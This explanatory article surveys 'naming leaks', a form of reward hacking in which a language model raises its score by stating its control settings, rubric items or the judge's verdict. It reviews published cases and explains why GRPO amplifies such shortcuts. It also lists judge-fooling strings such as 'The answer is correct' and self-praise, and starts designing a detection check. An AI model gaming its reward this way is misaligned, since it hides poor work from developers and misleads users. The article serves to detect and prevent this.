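# Detecting when a language model earns reward by naming its own control variables

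## What it means for a model to name its control variables

Developers often train a language model to write text that matches a setting, such as a reading level, a point on an emotion scale or a numbered style. A program or a second model scores how well each text matches, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers hope the model learns, for example, to write warmer letters when the setting specifies warmth. In some setups, the model can get the same score more easily by naming the setting in the letter, if the scorer gives credit for that.

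When a language model earns reward by naming its own control variables, it is doing a kind of reward hacking, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains as learning to exploit a reward that is an imperfect proxy for the real goal. This kind has no settled name, but "naming leak" will do. A few recorded cases show what the term should and shouldn't cover.

### Coordinates in place of a description

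The clearest recorded instance comes from *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), which trained Molmo, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, as a "speaker". The speaker received a photograph with a red box around one object and had to write a phrase that would let someone else find that object. For one of these photographs, a person wrote "bowl on bottom left".

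A second model acted as the listener. Given the photograph and the phrase, it returned a point in the image, and the speaker's reward depended on where that point landed. The researchers tried two listeners. They trained the first on eye-tracking records of people looking at a picture while hearing a description, so it estimates where a person would look at each word. The second was Molmo as released, which its developers had trained to locate objects by writing out point coordinates.

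The rule that turned the listener's points into reward also varied. Under the "any hit" rule, every word in the phrase earned reward if the point entered the box at any moment. Under the "last point" rule, only the listener's final point counted. A distance rule credited each word with how much closer it brought the point. The "before first hit" rule rewarded only the words up to the moment the point first entered the box, plus the marker that ends the phrase. Released Molmo has no gaze to follow, so for the word-by-word rules it received longer and longer beginnings of the phrase and pointed after each one.

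Some of the trained speakers then produced bare image coordinates where a description should have been. Wright and Suhr counted them:

| Listener during training | Reward rule | Outputs containing coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Released Molmo | Before first hit | 0.78% |
| Released Molmo | Distance | 0.02% |
| Released Molmo | Any hit | 0.01% |
| Released Molmo | One point, after the whole phrase | 0.00% |
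| Gaze model | Before first hit | 0.00% |
| Gaze model | Distance | 0.03% |
| Gaze model | Any hit | 0.01% |
| Gaze model | Last point | 0.01% |
| None (untrained speaker) | None | 0.00% |
| None (human writers) | None | 0.00% |

Only one speaker gave coordinates at a notable rate, about one phrase in 130. Wright and Suhr grant that this is uncommon but still read it as reward hacking, because a listener unlike a human leaves room for references that exploit the machine. They note that the released Molmo can understand references that people cannot, such as coordinates. When people heard this speaker's phrases read aloud and clicked on the picture, they found the object 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the untrained speaker. Coordinates can explain very little of that drop, since they appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs. The phrases had also shrunk to two words on average, and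 phrases that short are often ambiguous.

This is a small case, and the evidence is not conclusive. Wright and Suhr do not report how much reward the coordinate phrases earned, and training was least stable under this pairing of listener and rule. Still, the untrained speaker never wrote coordinates, and the same rule produced none with the gaze listener, so they most likely appeared because released Molmo could read them. The other rules produced almost no coordinates with Molmo as the listener, so a scorer that can read the setting is apparently not enough on its own.

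### An abstract one sentence long

Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, recorded something that looks like the same behaviour and mostly isn't. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write abstracts in the manner of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to order. The order is a form with eight fields, among them the research area, the organism, the kind of data and the sample size. A larger model reads each finished text and fills in the same form, and the reward is the share of fields that agree:

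reward = (number of matching fields) / 8

Training raised the match, and the texts got very short. One "abstract" that scored 8 out of 8 was a single sentence saying that the writers had tested experimentally whether changes to spatial memory formation preserve synaptic plasticity in *Drosophila* larvae. Real abstracts in the collection average around 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a statistical measure of how closely the output resembled them fell sharply.

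The sentence with the perfect mark names only the organism, according to Hu and colleagues' own field-by-field explanation, although they call the match explicit throughout. "Synaptic plasticity" implies neuroscience and the cellular scale. The sample size field counts as a match because fruit flies are animals and animal studies use replicates. The disease field required that there be no disease, and it counts as a match because the sentence mentions none.

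More importantly, the fields in the form described the content of the text, so stating them was part of the task. An abstract about fruit flies should mention fruit flies, whereas a description of a bowl should not include image coordinates. The hack was to write a sentence that left out everything else that makes an abstract. Searching for the field values would not have caught this, because good abstracts contain them too. Hu and colleagues instead mixed in ordinary imitation of longer texts, using the best-scoring of several candidates for each form. This kept the gain in control and made the output resemble real abstracts again.

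### The parts of the training loop

Suppose a company wants a model that writes to customers in an adjustable tone. Each request includes two numbers from 0 to 1, such as "warmth 0.8, formality 0.2", which means the message should be friendly and quite casual. The task is to tell a customer that her parcel will arrive late.

The language model in training is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a text. Warmth and formality are *control variables*, quantities that somebody sets from outside to steer the text. Each is also called a *coordinate* because its value is a position on a scale. The *scorer* turns the finished text into a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. The scorer can be a fixed formula, a trained classifier or regression model, or a listener like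 the ones above.

In the parcel example the scorer is a *judge*, meaning a language model with a prompt that tells it to score or classify text. Judges are easy to set up and can be easy to fool; in a run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one kept rewarding answers that were little more than the word "Solution". The judge here reads the message without seeing the target and gives its own estimate of the two tones. A program then computes

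reward = 1 − (|judged warmth − 0.8| + |judged formality − 0.2|) / 2

A message that the judge rates 0.6 for warmth and 0.4 for formality earns 0.80. The judge's two estimates are *scoring variables*, quantities that the scorer computes or reports while calculating the reward. Scoring variables don't have to match the control variables this closely. If a judge uses a checklist ("greets the customer by name", "avoids jargon"), for example, each item is a scoring variable.

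A training method turns rewards into changes in the policy. A common one is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The policy generates several texts for each prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. A text's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose four messages about the parcel earn 0.80, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.65. The average is 0.775, so the third message has an advantage of +0.175 and the fourth −0.125. Training makes the third message's wording more likely and the fourth's less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards.

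This arithmetic does not record how a message earned its reward, and neither do the methods used in the two cases above, so a naming leak is not specific to one algorithm. Wright and Suhr used REINFORCE, an older method that weights each token by its reward. Hu and colleagues used PPO, from which GRPO takes its limits on the size of each update.

Real training comes close to the parcel example. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty and formality. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite passages toward target scores, and penalized it according to its distance from the target. The prompts described the target in words, for example by asking the model to make the text slightly more formal. They used fixed formulas for scoring because people can audit them. The difficulty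 score is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, and the formality score from the mix of parts of speech.

### How the setting reaches the policy

The *control interface* is the part of the prompt or system through which control variables reach the policy, including their names, scales and format. In the picture experiments, it was the red box. In text-only training, it is usually text in the prompt, so the policy can copy the exact string.

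Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, puts the target at the head of the prompt as a tag with two numbers. Valence runs from negative to positive feeling and arousal from calm to excited, both on a scale from −1 to +1, so a target of (−0.35, +0.28) asks for something unhappy and agitated. The scorer is a regression model that Kim trained on sentences with human emotion ratings and then froze. It estimates the valence and arousal of a text, and the straight-line distance from the target is the error:

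error = √((estimated valence − target valence)² + (estimated arousal − target arousal)²)

The untrained model writes eight replies to each prompt. Pairs of replies whose errors differ by more than a set margin become training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. After this training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an average error of 0.092, compared with 0.138 for the same model given only an instruction in its prompt.

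Kim looked for reward hacking in the form of a collapse onto a few emotional clichés. The trained model's wording stayed almost as varied, but a judge blind to the method rated its replies less relevant, at 3.11 against 3.68 out of 5. Kim reports no replies that repeat the tag or its numbers, and no search for them. But the sample replies name feelings. For a happy and excited target, the narrator is "completely and utterly elated", and for an unhappy, agitated one, the reply opens with "Ugh, I'm so frustrated".

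A control variable can also be a code with no preset meaning. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places a prefix such as "Strategy 3 |" before each maths problem, with the number drawn at random from 1 to 5. It trains the model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and text that is more probable given the number in its prompt than on average across the five numbers. The aim is for the model to learn five different approaches, so that five attempts at one problem are less likely to all fail. Each number comes to mean whatever approach the model learns to use with it during training.

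Shah and colleagues report no answers that begin by repeating their own strategy number, though such answers would score well under such a reward. The full sample answers in their appendix have headings like "Strategy 1:", but the researchers seem to have added these themselves. They do report related behaviour. One model's habits included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax, and some failed runs ended with each strategy producing a different sort of gibberish. Anyone who knew which strategy number went with Spanish could recover it from a Spanish answer, although the answer never states it.

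### Two conditions

A text contains a naming leak when both of these hold:

1. The text states a control variable, a coordinate or a scoring variable.
2. The text scores higher because of that statement.

The second condition requires *S(y) > S(y′)*, where *y* is the text, *y′* is the same text without the statement, and *S* is the score against the current target. The difference must come from what the statement conveys.

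Adding the sentence "This note has warmth 0.8 and formality 0.2" to the late-parcel message that earned 0.80 would raise its reward to 1.00 if the judge then returned exactly those numbers. The message would be no friendlier than before, and the added sentence would confuse the customer.

A model can state its control variables in words as well as numbers. "A very warm, informal note from all of us" states both the warmth and formality settings. "So sorry, Maria, this one's on us" conveys the warmth the company wanted without stating either setting. When a judge scores with a checklist, the model can also state a scoring variable that may never have appeared in the prompt, as in "this message avoids jargon."

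The first condition excludes much reward hacking. In the picture experiments, the speaker trained with released Molmo and the distance rule put double spaces in 53% of its phrases. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. If they are right, the double spaces are a reward hack that doesn't name a control variable. Answering in Spanish to signal a strategy number falls outside the definition for the same reason, though auditors may have other reasons to look for it.

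The second condition depends on the scorer. The formality formula that Chang and colleagues used would treat the baffling sentence as a few more nouns and verbs to count. The sentence's grammar might shift the score slightly, but the formula can't use the information in "0.2". A judge could, so a developer who replaces a formula with a judge can create a leak without changing the policy.

Emotion words are harder to classify. "I'm so frustrated" directly states the emotion that the target valence and arousal values describe, and the regression model very probably responds to it. But people do write that way when they are frustrated, and Kim asked for text with a given emotional register without ruling out naming the emotion. Under that specification, the reply is a legitimate, if blunt, way to meet the target. The word "frustrated" would count as a leak only if the developer had specified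 that feeling should be shown through events and rhythm.

### Harmless mentions

Many texts meet the first condition for legitimate reasons. If a customer asks the writing assistant what tone it is using, "warmth 0.8, formality 0.2" is the correct answer, and penalizing it would teach the policy to avoid answering a fair question. Another customer may write about a lamp with its warmth dial at 0.8, and the reply has to repeat the figure.

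Models also preface their work with remarks about the request, such as "Sure, here's a more formal version". Chang and colleagues remove these remarks before computing their metrics, mainly so that they measure only the rewrite. Any mention of the setting in the removed text therefore cannot affect the result.

The red box in the picture experiments is a less clear example. Untrained Molmo often began its phrases by mentioning the box, and one trained speaker added that a bowl was "highlighted by a red box". Wright and Suhr take this habit as a sign that the model cannot tell what is useful to a listener. Mentioning the box names the control interface without giving a position in the image. But the model did this before any reward, and they offer no evidence that it raised the score, so what they report gives no reason to treat it as more than a bad habit.

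### Other things called leaks

Engineers already use "leak" for a training environment that reveals the answer to the policy. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of software agents in 147 environments and found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, mostly through feedback text, tool results and error messages. One coding environment listed the hidden tests by name after every failed submission. These environments give the policy information it was never supposed to have, whereas in a naming leak the policy is meant to have the setting, but its text reveals it to the scorer. Hiding the reference answer from the policy fixes the first kind of leak, but hiding the warmth setting from it would remove the control along with the leak.

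The two can overlap. Zarov and colleagues list rubrics among the things that environments leaked, and a policy that has seen the judge's rubric can recite the scoring variables.

"Leak" also refers to the exposure of private data. Hu and colleagues study this problem in models trained on clinical notes, which can memorize passages and later reproduce them. Their defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change a trained model's output. A generated note could harm a real patient by exposing their history, whether or not it names a setting or earns any reward. Text such as "Warmth 0.8" reveals a setting but no one's private data.

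## Why naming the variable raises the score, and how soon training finds it

When a scorer gives a model credit for naming a setting, training may or may not turn this into a habit. The outcome depends on how the training method converts scores into updates and how often the model named settings before training. A developer can examine both before starting a run.

### The bias term

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

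score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants to measure. Bias is whatever the judge adds or subtracts for other features of the text, such as length or flattery, and noise is random error.

The effect of naming the variable on the score belongs in the bias term. For example, if 0.80 was a fair score for the late-parcel message, the 0.20 it could gain by stating its settings would all be bias.

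Training uses only the sum of true quality and bias. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stays level or falls, which looks like progress on a plot of the reward.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward rises while correctness falls, for a verifier that either accepts or rejects each output. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 60% of outputs early in training, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward rises by a third, but the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%.

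The paper also proves that the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution whether the verifier accepts some wrong outputs or none, so no monitor that uses only this training record can tell the two situations apart. The proof assumes that nobody adds outside information about correctness. A developer who knows that customers should never read "warmth 0.8" has such information and can search the outputs for that phrase.

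### How GRPO magnifies a small lead

The amount that naming adds to the score can matter less than one might expect. After subtracting the group's average, standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose the policy writes eight messages for one prompt. One states the setting and scores 0.95, and the other seven score 0.50:

- average = (0.95 + 7 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.5563
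- standard deviation = √((0.3938² + 7 × 0.0563²) / 8) = 0.1488
- advantage of the message that names the setting = 0.3938 / 0.1488 = +2.65
- advantage of each other message = −0.0563 / 0.1488 = −0.38

Now suppose the message that names the setting scores only 0.51. Its lead over the others is 45 times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages come out at +2.65 and −0.38 again. When one output in a group of *G* beats an exact tie among the rest, its advantage is √(*G* − 1), however small the lead. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35 here.)

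*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Under that variant, the message that names the setting would have an advantage of +0.39 if it scored 0.95 but only +0.009 if it scored 0.51.

The division has the strongest effect in groups of two, where it discards everything except which output scored higher, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem when training a model to recommend items. In groups of eight, a recommendation that matched one person's choice out of 40 could receive the same advantage as one that matched all 40. The paper treats this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well despite the division once its designers also controlled the length of the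 recommendation lists.

The worst case requires seven tied scores, which a judge that gives fine-grained scores will seldom produce. Suppose the seven ordinary messages score 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. A message that names the setting and scores 0.95 still gets an advantage of about +2.52. If it scores 0.51 instead, it gets only +0.18, while the best ordinary message gets +1.63. Training could still learn to name the setting from such a small bonus, but slowly, over many groups in which the bonus happened to change the ranking.

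Ties are common when scores are coarse. In the abstract-writing experiment by Hu and colleagues, the score is the number of matching fields out of eight, and an output that matches just one more field than the rest, which all tie, can earn the full +2.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise in the score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when the reward was fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. A developer whose judge uses a fine scale therefore has a reason, unrelated to leaks, to consider dropping the division.

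The push towards naming the setting weakens as more messages name it. If *k* messages in a group of eight name the setting and all earn the same higher score, each has an advantage of √((8 − *k*)/*k*), which is +1.73 for two messages, +1.00 for four and +0.38 for seven. When all eight name it, every advantage is zero because the group has no ordinary message for comparison, so the rewards do not push the policy back.

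### When the scorer has to guess a code

Some training methods reward a text for revealing its setting. The developer draws a code *z* at random, the policy writes a text *y* with the code in its prompt, and a scorer estimates the probability *q(z|y)* that this code produced the text. The reward compares that estimate with the code's probability before anyone has read the text, *p(z)*:

reward = ln *q(z|y)* − ln *p(z)*

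The purpose is to make the policy behave differently for each code. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. With eight equally likely codes, *p(z)* is 1/8 and the rewards are:

| What the text gives away | Scorer's probability for the right code | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.00 |
| A recognizable style | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| A very recognizable style | 0.90 | 1.97 |
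| The code itself, in writing | 1.00 | 2.08 |

No text can earn more than ln 8, or 2.08 nats, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the scorer can read the code, the policy can reach this maximum at once by writing it in the text. The policy doesn't need to develop eight styles, and the scorer doesn't need to learn to tell them apart.

A better scorer would not fix this, since the scorer is already correct that a text saying "code 5" identifies code 5. In the parcel example, by contrast, the judge makes a mistake when it accepts a message's description of its own warmth. The developer wanted different styles but rewarded identifiability, which either a style or a label can provide.

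A scorer that recognizes styles well narrows the gap, from 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.50 to 0.11 at 0.90. But GRPO can undo much of this narrowing. If seven texts earn 1.97 and the one that states its code earns 2.08, that text has an advantage of +2.65.

### A reward for every token

*UpSkill*, the method that puts "Strategy 3 |" before a maths problem, uses a variation on this reward. Shah and colleagues calculate it token by token. For each token, they compare its probability under the strategy number in the prompt with its average probability under all five numbers, given the same text so far:

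token reward = ln [ *P*(token | actual number) / average of *P*(token | number) over the five numbers ]

The total is the sum over all tokens in the answer. The policy scores its own answer, because it supplies the probabilities. If it can use the number in its prompt to decide what to write, the result can affect the reward.

The actual number has a weight of one-fifth in the average, so the ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed 5. Each token can therefore earn at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. This limit is per token, so an answer of 100 tokens could in principle earn 161 nats.

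That departs from the quantity Shah and colleagues set out to maximize, the mutual information between the answer and the strategy number, which is how much a reader can learn about the number from the answer. With five equally likely numbers, the mutual information cannot exceed 1.61 nats, however long the answer is. An exact calculation would give more weight to the actual number once earlier tokens had revealed it, so later tokens would earn almost nothing. The formula instead weights all five numbers equally at every token. Shah and colleagues describe its average as an estimate of the mutual information, but because of the equal weights it can only match or overstate the true value.

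Whether repeating the number earns more reward depends on what the policy would write under the other numbers. Suppose the policy would open its answer with whichever number it was given. The first "3" then earns 1.61 nats, because the policy would not have written it under 1, 2, 4 or 5. If the policy would then copy that "3" regardless of the number in its prompt, a second "3" is equally likely under all five numbers and earns nothing. If it would instead restate the number in its prompt, the second "3" is again unique to strategy 3 and earns another 1.61 nats. A policy that does this could start five lines with its number and collect 8.05 nats, five times the most the whole answer can convey about the number.

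We can't tell from Shah and colleagues' figures whether any model did so. Their highest recorded average reward is 8.05, in two runs with Qwen, a family of open models. One run gave the reward a weight of 5, so the figure may be a single reward of 1.61 multiplied by 5. The other run had a weight of 1, but its entries are identical to the first run's and may have been copied by mistake. Anyone auditing such a setup should check in the code whether the reward is a sum, an average or a capped value.

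The same records show that a high reward of this kind doesn't guarantee correct answers. Two runs with a Llama model finished with average rewards of 6.33 and 6.35, but the model answered 67.3% of the training problems correctly in the first run and 1.0% in the second. Shah and colleagues name gibberish strategies as a common cause of such collapses. A smaller model often repeated one word or phrase endlessly. Shah and colleagues also note that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase more than different ways of solving a problem.

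The method still worked for two of the three models tested. On 500 held-out school maths problems, with five attempts at each, the Qwen model solved 93.0% at least once, compared with 89.8% after training on correctness alone and 86.0% before either kind of training. The Llama model solved 94.0%, compared with 93.2% and 90.4%. The small model's score fell from 70.4% to 60.6%. Much of Qwen's gain came within about 250 training steps, when the reward for distinguishable answers rose abruptly.

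A reward for correctness discourages gibberish, which gets the answer wrong, but it doesn't discourage the model from naming its control variable, because an answer that opens with "Strategy 3" can still be correct.

### Biases planted in a judge

None of this arithmetic gives the step at which a policy will discover a shortcut. Wang and colleagues measured it by building a training environment, CHERRL, in which they know the judge's bias because they put it there. Two judges read each output. One scores it against the task's rubric, and the other checks for a single planted feature. The policy receives

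reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B as the policy with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges, with different prompts. They used two task collections, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. On each, they planted four features, one per run: favoured words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout.

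Wang and colleagues needed a firm definition of when hacking begins, partly to test an agent that searches training logs for it. They define onset as the first step at which the average bonus per output reaches a threshold and the feature appears in a large enough share of the outputs that scored at least 0.99. They smoothed both measures over five steps and tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with bonuses from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They then used the onset step that came up most often.

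The table gives that step for each run, with the range across the 12 combinations. The last column gives the trained model's score on a test of the same kind of task. Models trained without a planted bias scored 33.3 on instructions and 47.4 on health.

| Tasks | Planted feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
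| Health | Favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | None | – | – |
| Health | Fixed layout | None | – | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good work before any hacking starts. Wang and colleagues took the outputs from the first 60 steps and counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success. They divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful output by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means no association. The 0.53 for self-praise means its odds were about half as high in successful outputs as in unsuccessful ones.

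Features with lower ratios mostly took longer to become common. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces it along with the work until it is common enough for the bonus to take over reinforcing it. Moya and colleagues' theory has a similar mechanism. In their equations, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows faster when changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over right ones.

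Six runs are few, though, and the odds ratio doesn't exactly match the order of onset, since favoured words on the instruction tasks had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. The judge gave the same bonus in all eight runs, but in two of them the policy never learned to earn it, and the rubric score and the full reward stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues explain these two runs by the rarity of the features. Answers to instructions seldom end with a blessing, and answers to health questions seldom follow a rigid layout. The researchers think longer training might have uncovered both shortcuts but did not test this.

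Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for favoured words on the health tasks from step 133 to step 70, and the onset for the fixed layout from step 316 to step 262. This fits the GRPO example with unequal scores, where a larger lead stands out more clearly from the ordinary spread.

Once a policy had found a shortcut, it seemed to spread faster if the feature was easier to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the favoured words every time, blessing phrases in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the fixed layout in only 66%. The layout also spread far more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs whatever the size of the bonus. Copying a number from a prompt is about as easy as writing gets, so a naming leak would probably spread quickly once discovered.

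All six hacked models scored lower on their own kind of task than models trained without the planted bias. The two that learned self-praise did worst and fell below the untrained model, which had scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. On Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a language-model judge, some of the hacked models lost little or nothing. The model that learned to praise itself while training on instructions scored 10.5 there, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge shares some of the planted biases. If so, a second judge can miss the damage because it has the same bias that caused it.

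Self-praise and favoured words come closest to naming a control variable. The self-praise included closing remarks that said the answer complied with the request. A remark such as "this message avoids jargon" would also claim compliance, but would state a rubric item as well. The favoured words included "empower" in one run and "feel free" in the other, and the policy earned the bonus just for using them. But these features were not control variables, and the policy was not told about them, so it had to find each one by chance. A policy with "warmth 0.8" in its prompt already has the string, which should make discovery easier, although CHERRL does not test this.

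### How often the policy writes it, and how often the judge accepts it

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered maths problems, and a language-model judge compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 families of worthless answers that such judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and the bare claim that the answer is correct.

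They measured two rates before training: how often the starting policy produces a string, and how often the judge accepts it. The policy writes 256 outputs at each training step, so the number of rewarded uses to expect per step, which they call *exposure*, is

exposure = 256 × (rate at which the policy writes the string) × (rate at which the judge accepts it)

In one run, the starting policy boasted about "advanced algorithms" and then declared the answer correct in 2.13% of its outputs. The judge accepted this boast 61% of the time, and its exposure was 3.33. The judge accepted a rival string, "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of outputs, for an exposure of about 1.35. The boast was the first to spread rapidly, at step 60.

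This held across the study. Lyu and colleagues counted a string as exploited when its share of test outputs that were wrong but accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next test. That happened in 12 of their 36 main runs. The string exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In five of the 12, it was neither the string the policy wrote most often nor the one the judge accepted most often. In six further runs, the policy wrote one string more often and the judge accepted another more often, and the string with higher exposure was exploited first each time.

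Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. Doubling exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, no string with an exposure below 1.92 rose sharply in use.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of its safety. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and a related judge classified 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted "{" and "Thought process:" far more often.

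All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the GRPO arithmetic helps explain why. On those problems, the judges that were fooled accepted about a fifth of the outputs early in training, so an accepted trick stood out from its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, most of the group earned the reward honestly, and the same trick had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. The counterpart in controlled writing would be settings that the policy seldom reaches honestly, such as very warm and very formal in the same message.

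Exposure is a weaker predictor of what happens later. In several runs a second string replaced the winner, and each time the judge accepted the replacement more often. Once the winner fills most of a group, another string needs a higher acceptance rate to stand out. A developer who finds an early leak and leaves it in place because it seems mild could end up with a more effective one.

Some of the 14 families come close to naming leaks. "The answer is correct" states the verdict that the judge is supposed to reach, and that verdict is a scoring variable. But several of these judges also accepted a lone "{", which makes no claim, so we can't assume that stating the verdict is what worked. The judges may have been bad at scoring any answer without mathematics.

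The experiment also depended on seeding: Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on examples that contained the strings before it would write them often enough. In the main runs, strings replaced about a quarter of those examples. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy belonged to any of the 14 families, and runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The results therefore apply to a policy that already writes such strings occasionally, and they come from one small model.

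### The same starting rate, different dates

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give a reason for caution about using the starting rate to forecast how soon training finds a trick. They trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 separate runs. In some runs the model could write its own version of the tests that graded it, and in others it could pass by hard-coding the answers to examples in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which half of the outputs used the trick.

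A model that cheated more often at the start did not always reach the onset earlier. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem, and it varied by chance between runs of the same setup. Starting with easy problems tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because honest solutions were scarce by the time training reached the hard problems. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose orderings that would delay the onset, and in real runs it came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

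The onset also tended to come earlier with more outputs per problem, as probability would suggest. If the policy names its setting in 1% of outputs, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one such output, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training recipe fixed and asked mainly which of several tricks would win. It does mean their figure of 1.92 shouldn't be used as a general safety limit. Neither study involved a control variable, so a developer who wants to know when a naming leak would appear would have to run a small version of the actual training.

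### Questions to ask before training

Three questions cover most of what a developer can find out in advance. Applied to setups from the literature, they give these answers:

| Setup | Does the policy see the setting as text? | Could the scorer use it? | Does the untrained model write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an object to released Molmo (Wright and Suhr) | No, it sees a red box | Yes, Molmo reads coordinates | Never in their count |
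| Rewriting to a reading level and formality (Chang and colleagues) | Yes, in words | No, formulas do the scoring | Not reported |
| Replies with a target emotion (Kim) | Yes, as two numbers | Emotion words very probably, numbers unknown | Not reported |
| Strategies for maths problems (Shah and colleagues) | Yes, as a number | Yes, through the policy's own probabilities | Not reported |

To check whether the policy sees the names, the developer should search the prompt for the settings themselves, rubric items, and anything else the scorer reports. Finding none of these is only partly reassuring, since the speaker in the picture experiment never received coordinates as text but could work them out from the position of the box.

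To test whether the scorer responds to a stated setting, a developer can take a few hundred ordinary outputs, add a sentence that states the setting, and score both versions. The developer should then compare the average gain with the usual spread of scores within a group, since that spread largely determines how strongly GRPO will reinforce the gain. If the reward is based on identifying a code, stating the code will raise the score once the scorer can recognize it in writing.

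Sampling the untrained model on the real training prompts, with the settings in place, shows how often it already writes these strings. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each starting model and set of problems. If a string never appears in that many samples, its true rate is very probably below 0.075%, or fewer than one use every five steps at 256 outputs per step. If it appears ten times and the judge rewards it in 80% of cases, the policy will collect about one reward for naming every two steps. That is roughly a quarter of the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a string's use grow rapidly, but a longer run or larger groups could make up the difference. A count of zero does not rule the behaviour out, because one trained version of the speaker in the picture experiment wrote coordinates even though the untrained speaker never did.

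## Building a check that reads the text

The simplest leak check reads a model's outputs and flags those that state a setting. A naming leak also requires that the statement raised the score. To test that, a developer has to remove the statement and score the text again.

Building a text check takes five steps: listing the names that could leak, sorting the forms a leak can take, writing patterns for the exact forms, adding a judge for the other forms, and measuring the errors on human-labelled texts. Researchers have published checks for other leaks, such as answers that appear in hints. Much of their design carries over to the parcel example, but their error rates may not.

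### List every name

The list should come from the prompts that the code actually sends, because templates often add labels that nobody remembers writing. Suppose the company's requests put "warmth 0.8, formality 0.2" under the heading "Tone settings", and the judge's prompt asks for a "tone rating" on each scale. The list would then contain:

- the variable names, "warmth" and "formality", and any abbreviations in the prompt, such as "W" and "F"
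- the values in this request, 0.8 and 0.2
- the scale, 0 to 1, and its equivalents in percentages and marks out of ten
- the field label "Tone settings"
- the scoring term "tone rating", and every checklist item if the judge uses a checklist
- ordinary words for the ends of each scale, such as "friendly", "cold", "formal" and "casual"

The values change with each request, so the program has to fill them in every time. The other entries stay the same until somebody edits a prompt.

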